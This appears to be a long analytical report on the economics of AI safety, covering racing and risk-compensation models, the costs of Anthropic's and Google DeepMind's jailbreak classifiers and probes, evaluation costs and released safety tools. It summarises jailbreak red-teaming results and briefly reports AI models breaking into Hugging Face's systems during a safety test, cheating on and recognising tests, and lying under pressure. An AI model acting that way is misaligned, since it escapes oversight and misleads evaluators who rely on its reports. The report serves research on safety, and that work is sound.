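A standard for both companies can prevent this. If the provider must reach a safety level of 1 and the deployer must then raise the product to 2, safety is double its unregulated level and both companies earn 1. Each would have been willing to do more without the standard if it could have relied on the other.

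Tsoy attributes the different result to the simpler way that Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too, because Tsoy assumes that the provider negotiates its fee after training the model, so it earns less if it leaves the safety work to its customers. A weak standard for deployers is more likely to benefit the provider if the provider and deployers have already agreed on how to share the revenue.

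### What builders can win back

Builders can reply that a head start is worth money even if everyone eventually copies the tool. In their study of how firms capture the returns from research and development, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cite earlier research on aircraft and semiconductors that documents the value of being first and learning through experience.

The simplified version of Nordhaus's calculation shows roughly how much this might help. If an innovator's share shrank by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, it would keep 3.3 per cent of the total benefit instead of 2.2. If it kept half of the benefit in the first year instead of 7 per cent, it would keep about 16 per cent of the total, even if rivals caught up as fast as before. A builder therefore gains more from being able to charge a high price at the start than from a somewhat longer lead, but even then most of the benefit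 goes to others.

Bargaining power can make a larger difference. In the travel agency example, if the share φ of the provider (the builder) is 0.9 instead of one half, the provider trains on about 13 batches and gains about 13 units, while the eight agencies together gain less than 3.

The agencies also gain less than 3 if the provider is very weak (φ = 0.1), because it then does hardly any safety training. They gain most when φ is 0.5. In Tsoy's formulas, the best φ for deployers always equals ρ, as long as they still do some training of their own. Later users therefore want a builder that can charge enough to make safety training worthwhile, unless it has some other reason to do it.

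Builders gain less when deployers can switch to a rival provider. In Tsoy's model, the threat of switching lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged, so the gain shifts to the deployers. This requires some cost of switching, because otherwise providers would cut prices until none made a profit.

A builder with many customers still has an advantage over a new competitor. In Tsoy's version, a newcomer trying to win a single deployer with an equally safe model has to charge that deployer the full cost of its safety training. The established provider can spread the same cost over all its customers. With eight deployers and φ at one half, it collects four times what the training cost. Its existing customers are a complementary asset in Teece's sense.

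Open release would take away that advantage. A newcomer that could download the builder's safety data and methods would have almost no training costs to recover, so the builder could no longer charge deployers much for its safety work. The newcomer would not profit much either, because in this model it only charges enough to cover its costs. Nearly all the saving would go to deployers, and then to their customers if competition forced deployers to cut prices.

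## The case that competition turns cheaper safety into speed

Competing developers can give away a saving by moving faster as well as by lowering prices. Suppose one of the five developers with the free tool spends its saving on finishing its next model a month early. The other four lose customers unless they do the same. Once they do, every model arrives a month early and no developer is ahead.

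Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, calculate a developer's chance of winning an AI race by dividing its performance by the total performance of all developers. Two developers with a performance of 10 each have an even chance. If both spend what they save on safety to reach 15, the chance is still even. Customers get a better model, but the public may also face more risk.

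### Risk compensation and the break-even point

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. Suppose a tool halves the risk per unit of speed, where speed stands for how quickly a developer releases models, how capable they are or how widely people use them. Total risk then stays the same if speed doubles, falls if speed rises by less and grows if it rises by more. For example, total risk falls by 25 per cent if speed rises by half (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), but grows by 25 per cent if speed rises to two and a half times its old level (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25).

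If risk is proportional to speed, developers cancel the benefit of a tool that removes a fraction f of the risk by going 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If the tool removes 10 per cent of the risk, they cancel the benefit by going 11 per cent faster. If it removes 90 per cent, they would have to go ten times as fast. Small improvements are therefore the easiest to cancel. They are even easier to cancel if risk grows faster than speed. If it grows with the square of speed, going 41 per cent faster cancels a halving of the risk.

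### What happened with cars

The classic evidence for risk compensation is Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). Engineering studies had implied that American road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the safety devices the law required in cars. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses and other offsetting effects had cancelled almost all of this benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. The same pattern would be worrying for AI because many of the possible victims, like those pedestrians, are not customers.

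Later studies mostly disagreed with Peltzman. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths from seat belts and federal standards, while Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles and adjusted for their type and age. Regulated cars had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

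Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

So drivers probably offset only a small part of the benefit. But most drivers gain little by arriving before the car in the next lane, while an AI developer may gain a great deal by releasing first. We can't learn from the car studies how much this difference matters, so researchers have turned to models of races.

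### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

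Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it x/n. The two effects balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 1.5 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. Five teams choose 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent.

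The model has no variable for safety technology, but it is easy to add one. One possible tool halves the score that a team gives up for each unit of safety, much as a lower alignment tax would. This has the same effect as doubling µ, so the teams choose more safety. Another possible tool halves the chance of disaster at every safety level. Precautions then prevent half as many disasters as before but cost just as much speed, and the teams in this example stop taking any. If all teams adopt the tool, the risk of disaster is as follows:

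| | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 25% | 70% |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 0% | 40% |
| Disaster is half as likely at every safety level | 50% | 50% |

The tool that makes safety cheaper helps in both races, but the one that makes recklessness less dangerous helps only in the race with five teams, which were taking few precautions to begin with. In the race with two teams, which were fairly careful, the teams respond to the second tool by giving up more safety than it provides.

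These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. In its model, a team's chance of beating its one rival is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, d is the team's lead and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 73 per cent when m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because cutting corners then does more to raise a team's chance of winning.

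### When safer technology increases the danger

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built to explain how cheaper safety could fail to reduce risk. In the hypothetical case it starts from, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

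In the model, companies face a trade-off between safety and performance. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, and companies respond by choosing systems with higher performance and more risk. This can cancel the whole safety benefit, but not if companies are already at a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. A company that cares little about safety may already be at that boundary, in which case a safety tool reduces its risk without making it go faster. If companies are more careful, small safety improvements may not reduce total risk, which starts to fall only when alignment becomes cheap enough for them to reach the boundary.

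Total risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research itself raises the performance boundary, as RLHF may have done.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that risk can rise under less unusual conditions. In its model, two states compete for a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful technology it has, or, if it understands the technology well enough, deploy a weaker version. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, and both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

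In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 per cent, both can hold back for the time being. A tool that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore removes the reason for restraint, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Any further reduction in risk helps, because the states are already deploying everything they have.

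Greater hostility between the states never makes the race less dangerous, but it does make safety tools more likely to help. Hostile states are already more willing to deploy their most powerful technology, so safety tools can reduce their restraint less. The draft is about governments and military technology, and it assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. Companies with paying customers may behave differently.

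### Whether the saving has to become speed

A developer could also keep the money. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power spent on performance and safety, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

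The paper itself studies cheaper computing power. With two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both one half and each developer doubles both kinds of spending. The odds of safety then rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29 per cent if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues checked the rule numerically in many cases but did not prove it.

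A better safety tool raises A. If the two developers' systems are already very unlikely to cause a disaster, the equations imply that doubling A multiplies the odds of safety by about 2^(1/(1+α)), or 1.6 when α is one half. The risk of disaster then falls by about 37 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the developers had not changed their behaviour. They also spend about 37 per cent less on safety, a little like the provider that leaves safety to its deployer in the model by Laufer and colleagues. They keep most of the saving and spend hardly any more on performance, because the prize for winning is no bigger than before.

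That result depends on developers being able to buy as much computing power as they want. If they were short of money or chips, they could put anything they saved on safety into performance. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Each firm devotes a larger share to speed when more firms are in the race, though extra resources may make the race safer when there are few. Savings on safety act much like extra resources, so they are more likely to go into speed in a crowded market.

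Developers might also use the saving to add more safeguards. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and choose the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. If such a developer will accept a 5 per cent loss of usefulness and one safeguard starts to reduce usefulness by less, it can add another within the same limit. However, Redwood Research warns that developers do not always choose safety measures this way.

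### Racing or pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a risk of disaster, which in the simplest version has a constant rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either can happen.

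With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a λ of 1.2, the danger keeps both firms at the safe level. A tool that halves λ to 0.6 makes racing possible. A second halving, to 0.3, rules out lasting restraint, and firms that were running no risk now run some. But if safety research speeds up, raising g to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing is then not an equilibrium even at a λ of 0.3, because the firms have little to gain by going faster than safety allows.

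This is close to the result in the table of two and five teams. Cheap tools that let safety keep up with capability make restraint easier, while tools that reduce the consequences of letting capability get ahead of safety make it harder. Many real tools probably do some of both.

All these models assume that developers respond to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The experiment changed the maximum risk that players faced, but their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, not with that risk. If developers behave like the players, a cheaper safeguard won't make them reckless, but falling behind might. However, the players bore the risk of their unsafe choices themselves, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on others.

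### Adoption or speed

The main counterargument is Leike's point that developers in a competitive market can't sustain a high alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, although Leike notes that they also differed in other ways. If safeguards like these had almost no downside, rivals would have little reason to leave them out.

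Leike may be right about adoption even if cheaper safety also leads to faster releases, so counting how many developers adopt a tool can't show which effect is larger. Measuring total harm after a safeguard becomes much cheaper is a better test. If adoption is the main effect, developers that had gone without the safeguard should start using it, release schedules should stay roughly on trend, and the number of serious incidents should fall. If speed is the main effect, developers should release models sooner after training or offer risky features to more people, and the number of serious incidents should fall only slightly or even rise.

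Comparing products that need the safeguard with products that don't would help. A cheaper classifier for questions about biological weapons might bring forward the release of a model that is good at biology, but it shouldn't affect an image generator. Without such a comparison, faster chips could also explain the earlier release. Even a clear effect would not prove that competition caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates competition between developers from two other reasons for them to hurry: they are impatient for profits, and others bear part of the risk.

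The case for this third view rests on models and an analogy with cars. It includes no documented release from 2025 or 2026 that a developer made earlier or more widely because a safeguard had become cheaper. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports one step of the argument, because it shows that safety problems can delay a release that a cheaper solution might have allowed. OpenAI also showed some restraint, and in most of these models the careful developers are the ones with room to speed up.

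## Which safety costs have fallen and which have risen

Runtime safeguards have become far cheaper to run at two large developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Software now does more of the routine work of evaluation, but a trustworthy test of a new model costs more than it did a few years ago. The cost of alignment training is harder to track, because AI models are taking over some of the human work while at least one developer is putting more staff time into safety.

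### Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that starts from a written "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Claude wrote many example prompts and answers for each kind, and Anthropic used them to train two classifiers, one to screen what users typed and one to screen Claude's answers.

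Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for a prize of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It refused an additional 0.38 per cent of users' ordinary requests, a difference that could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased the computing power needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7 per cent, more than double the 10 per cent that Leike had thought might be prohibitive.

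*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lowered the cost, although its first step raised it. The 2025 design judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful exchange if each half looked harmless alone. The 2026 paper replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This took a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the exchange classifier costs 50% more than the first-generation system.

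The next step was a classifier cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't annoy the user, so the small classifier can be crude and flag too many exchanges.

Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small one uses a third of a unit and checks every exchange, while the larger one checks about 10 per cent of them, adding an average of 0.1 units per exchange. The total is 0.433 units, or 27.8 on the scale where the first generation uses 100. The small classifier, which is the first stage of the cascade, accounts for 77 per cent of that total, so any further large saving had to come from there.

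The team used an activation probe for that stage. Claude computes its activations anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

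Training the probe took some care because each training label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it, and gave most weight in training to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. Each change improved the results, and the two together worked best.

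In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The whole system costs 3.5 on the same scale.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
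| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving came from two changes. A newer classifier and more efficient software cut the cost from 150 to about 64, which is what the cascade's larger classifier would cost if it read every exchange (27.8/0.433). That is a factor of 2.3. (Cunningham and colleagues put it at 3, which doesn't quite fit their other numbers.) Running that classifier on only 5.5 per cent of traffic cut the cost by another factor of 18. The first saving came largely from general progress in small language models. The second came from a safety design that Anthropic has published, so rivals can copy it if they have access to their own model's activations. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access and depends on its provider for the saving.

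Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to computing costs. That figure is for Claude Opus 4.0 and the 23.7 per cent was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two are not strictly comparable. They are still consistent with the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 is about 0.8.

The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 came from that small 2025 sample. In the newer comparison, the first-generation system refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, so a fall to 0.05 per cent is a drop of about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month in which the safeguard ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

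Anthropic paid people to attack each system to test its robustness, a practice known as red-teaming. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one such vulnerability in the final system, and it didn't work on every question.

One success is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the final system were only as robust as the first generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system is probably at least as robust as the first generation, at about a twenty-ninth of the cost,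 but the evidence that it is more robust than the cascade is weak.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found an even larger gap in cost. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions. They compared the probes with using a second language model to classify each prompt, which can double the cost of serving a customer if that model is as capable as the first. The probes were over 10,000 times cheaper and had comparable accuracy.

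"Comparable" depends on how a developer weighs different mistakes. The team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on legitimate security work 2, because real attacks are rare. By this measure the probe they selected had an error of 2.6 per cent and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.0, with wide margins of error. The results for particular kinds of attack differ much more:

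| Share of attacks missed | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks in very long inputs | 3% | 6% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26% | 14% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42% | 21% |

Google DeepMind also tried a cascade. Its probe flags or clears the obvious cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model, whereas Anthropic's probe can only clear an exchange or pass it on. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

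Long inputs were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. One such probe, trained on short prompts, missed 99 per cent of attacks in long ones. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the data no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The team's selected probe instead takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3 per cent after training on short prompts alone. Google DeepMind has published the design, so later users can avoid both the missed attacks and the expensive training.

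The probes did little to stop adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods until something works. Kramár and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to stop such attackers with this kind of classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results suggest that paying for a language model would not solve the problem either. The researchers expect developers to need other measures as well, such as action against individual users.

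The cost of inventing such tools may also be starting to fall. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, produced a probe design that performed about as well as the team's own best.

### Alignment training

Early alignment training relied on people, such as InstructGPT's contractors, to write and rank answers. AI models can now do part of that job. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train Claude, a model judges answers against written principles, so people have fewer answers to compare. Anthropic used the same idea for its classifiers, and the labels for the probe came from another classifier.

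Human judgements probably cost far more than judgements from a language model. ContextQA's *Real cost of AI agent evaluation* cites 2026 figures from the magazine CIO of $5 to $50 for a person to review one item and a fraction of a cent for a model. At those prices, 100,000 judgements would cost between $500,000 and $5 million from people and less than $1,000 from a model. ContextQA sells testing software, though, and the figures are for reviewing AI agents' work. Comparing two short chatbot answers takes a person less time, so the gap in alignment training is likely to be smaller.

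People still set the standard. Someone has to write the constitution, and a contractor supplied the harmless questions used to train Anthropic's first classifiers on what to let through. If a model both writes and labels the training data, its mistakes can pass into the system it trains.

Cheaper labels have not made safety work as a whole cheap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. The increase came partly from new employees and partly from researchers who moved from other areas. It grew faster after July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

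In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 per cent more than in September. The company's own cost is presumably lower, and the figure covers all research, not just safety. But the saving from automated labelling still looks small compared with this increase.

The cost of alignment training is also getting harder to estimate, because developers use similar methods to make models more capable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. A developer's total spending on this stage of training therefore doesn't measure its alignment tax. InstructGPT's computing cost, under 2 per cent of GPT-3's, is also an unreliable guide, because it dates from before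 models were trained on long tasks of this kind.

### Running an evaluation

Automation has saved evaluators a lot of time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes software that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by testing AI agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Free programs such as Petri, which uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models, also save staff time.

Tests with fixed questions have also become much cheaper. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers could use 100 to 200 times less computing on HELM, a large set of language tests, and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2 per cent. Most questions add little information, because nearly all good models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

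This works much less well for agents. One task can take an agent hundreds of steps, and the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Dropping the tasks that are too easy or too hard reduces the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran nine models on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 for each of its 21,730 runs. Measuring how reliable the agents are requires repeated runs, and repeating everything eight times would cost about $320,000. A full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one agent, or more than $75,000 with eight repetitions.

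Repetition matters because a single run can be misleading. Hugging Face gives the example of agents that succeed on 60 per cent of tasks in one attempt but on only 25 per cent if they must succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the second figure would be below 2 per cent. So the agents are dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and one run can't show which are which. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour has the same problem, since a model that behaves well once may behave dangerously the next time.

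Spending more does not guarantee a better result. In one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 to evaluate completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another completed 42 per cent for $171. The cost of grading also depends on the model used as judge. Grading one PaperBench attempt cost $66 with a small OpenAI model and about $830 with a larger one.

Many of these tests measure general ability, so not all of their cost counts as safety spending. But developers justify releases partly by showing that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities, which requires tests hard enough that the model can fail them.

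### Finding tests that are hard enough

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. Finding out how long the tasks take people is more expensive than the resulting runs, roughly 1,800 per model, which computers can do.

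*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a member of METR's staff, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that take 32 hours each. With two people per task, the human baselines alone would need 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. The whole of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, cost about $100,000, which shocked academics in 2024.

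The $1 million may be too high. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* says that METR valued human work at $150 an hour in another study, which would put the cost at $480,000. Either way, the cost grows with the length of the tasks. METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. If new tests have to keep up, a set of 50 tasks would take eight times as much human work a year later.

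Without harder tests, evaluators can no longer say what a model is unable to do. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80 per cent of METR's tasks in early 2026. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the range was 60 hours. The model had also reached the top of Anthropic's tests for one of its danger thresholds, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude could fully replace a junior colleague who worked remotely, and they said no. The survey surely cost less than a new benchmark, but outsiders have good reason to trust it less.

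Cheap, rough baselines for how long tasks take humans can show how fast models are improving. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold, which a developer needs to know before release. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

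By November METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations themselves. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, automation makes existing tests cheaper to run but helps evaluators much less with inventing new ones.

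Some of the strain on evaluators has little to do with the price of a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a new model before its release. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests even if they could afford them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that models were also cheating more and learning to recognise tests. Evaluators then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not know it was being tested.

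Harder tests can also require expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered a cybersecurity benchmark based on undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A close look inside a company takes even more staff time. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a total of 44 weeks of skilled work, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence because it might have helped competitors, so other evaluators can't reuse much of what METR learned.

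Even for ordinary tests, developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same evaluation on the same model. Hugging Face recommends that they publish detailed results in a shared format. If two groups shared each result, the cost per group would halve without any improvement in the tests.

### Unit costs, total bills and quality

When the overhead of classifiers like Anthropic's falls from 23.7 to 1 per cent, the developer spends less on them in total unless the computing it does for customers grows about 24-fold. A successful AI company could grow that much, but it would take a long time.

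The saving is also largest for developers with the most traffic. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing for its customers would save $227 million, while one that spends $10 million would save $2.27 million. A new benchmark costs about the same for small and large developers, so published tests help small developers most.

Wrongly refused requests may replace computing as the main burden of safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's probes detect cyberattacks. Running a probe for another danger takes almost no extra computing, but each probe adds its own errors. If five safeguards each refused a different 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, a service with a billion harmless requests a month would wrongly refuse 2.5 million of them.

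Cheaper safeguards can be as good as expensive ones, at least when developers combine them well. In a test on about 7,000 past jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe let through nearly as few as a much more expensive classifier, though on its own it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the two made different mistakes, averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than a more expensive combination of two ordinary classifiers.

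Whether evaluations have become cheaper depends on what they are for. A 100-question version of a 14,000-question exam may be enough to show which of two models is better. But if a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a thousand, a random set of 100 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. The full exam would turn up about 14 examples.

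## How released tools spread and what their new users still pay

A builder can release a safety tool in several forms, which leave different amounts of work to later users:

| What the builder releases | Example | What the later user still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paper | OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules | Write the code, produce the training data and train its own model |
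| Code | Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models | Choose or write the tests, pay for computing and interpret the results |
| Model weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a written policy | Write the policy, run the model and look for its mistakes |
| Data | MASK, a set of questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure | Run or train a model on it and correct any flaws |
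| A free hosted service | OpenAI's moderation service, which labels harmful text | Send users' text to another company and accept any changes it makes |

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has used both papers and data from elsewhere. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it trained its model on examples of reasoning about a refusal policy, much as OpenAI had described, but the policy and the examples had to be its own. It also used a modified version of MASK, on which Grok 4.20 lied 27 per cent of the time. The company later changed the grading too, because the original counted obvious role-play as lying. On the corrected test Grok 4.6 lied only 1.9 per cent of the time, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) (SpaceXAI is the company's new trading name). With a new model and new grading, the two scores can't show how much more honest Grok became.

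A hosted service takes the least work but gives the user the least control. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, warn that providers may update their models unexpectedly. Some also don't return the probability scores that a developer needs to calculate standard measures of accuracy. The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University funded to promote open tools, so it is sympathetic to them. But it also reports that many open tools duplicate each other and don't work together, which makes adopting them slower and more expensive.

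### Inspect

Inspect is software for building, running and scoring tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released it in May 2024. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that JJ Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, created it during a sabbatical at the institute.

A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, which might include giving the model a web browser or prompting it to criticise its first attempt. The scorer compares the answer with the correct one. A team can replace one part and keep the others. Inspect also retries failed runs and can confine an agent's code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage other systems.

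By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and its companion library had over 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The library had about 70 a year earlier. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own open-source cloud platform on top of it.

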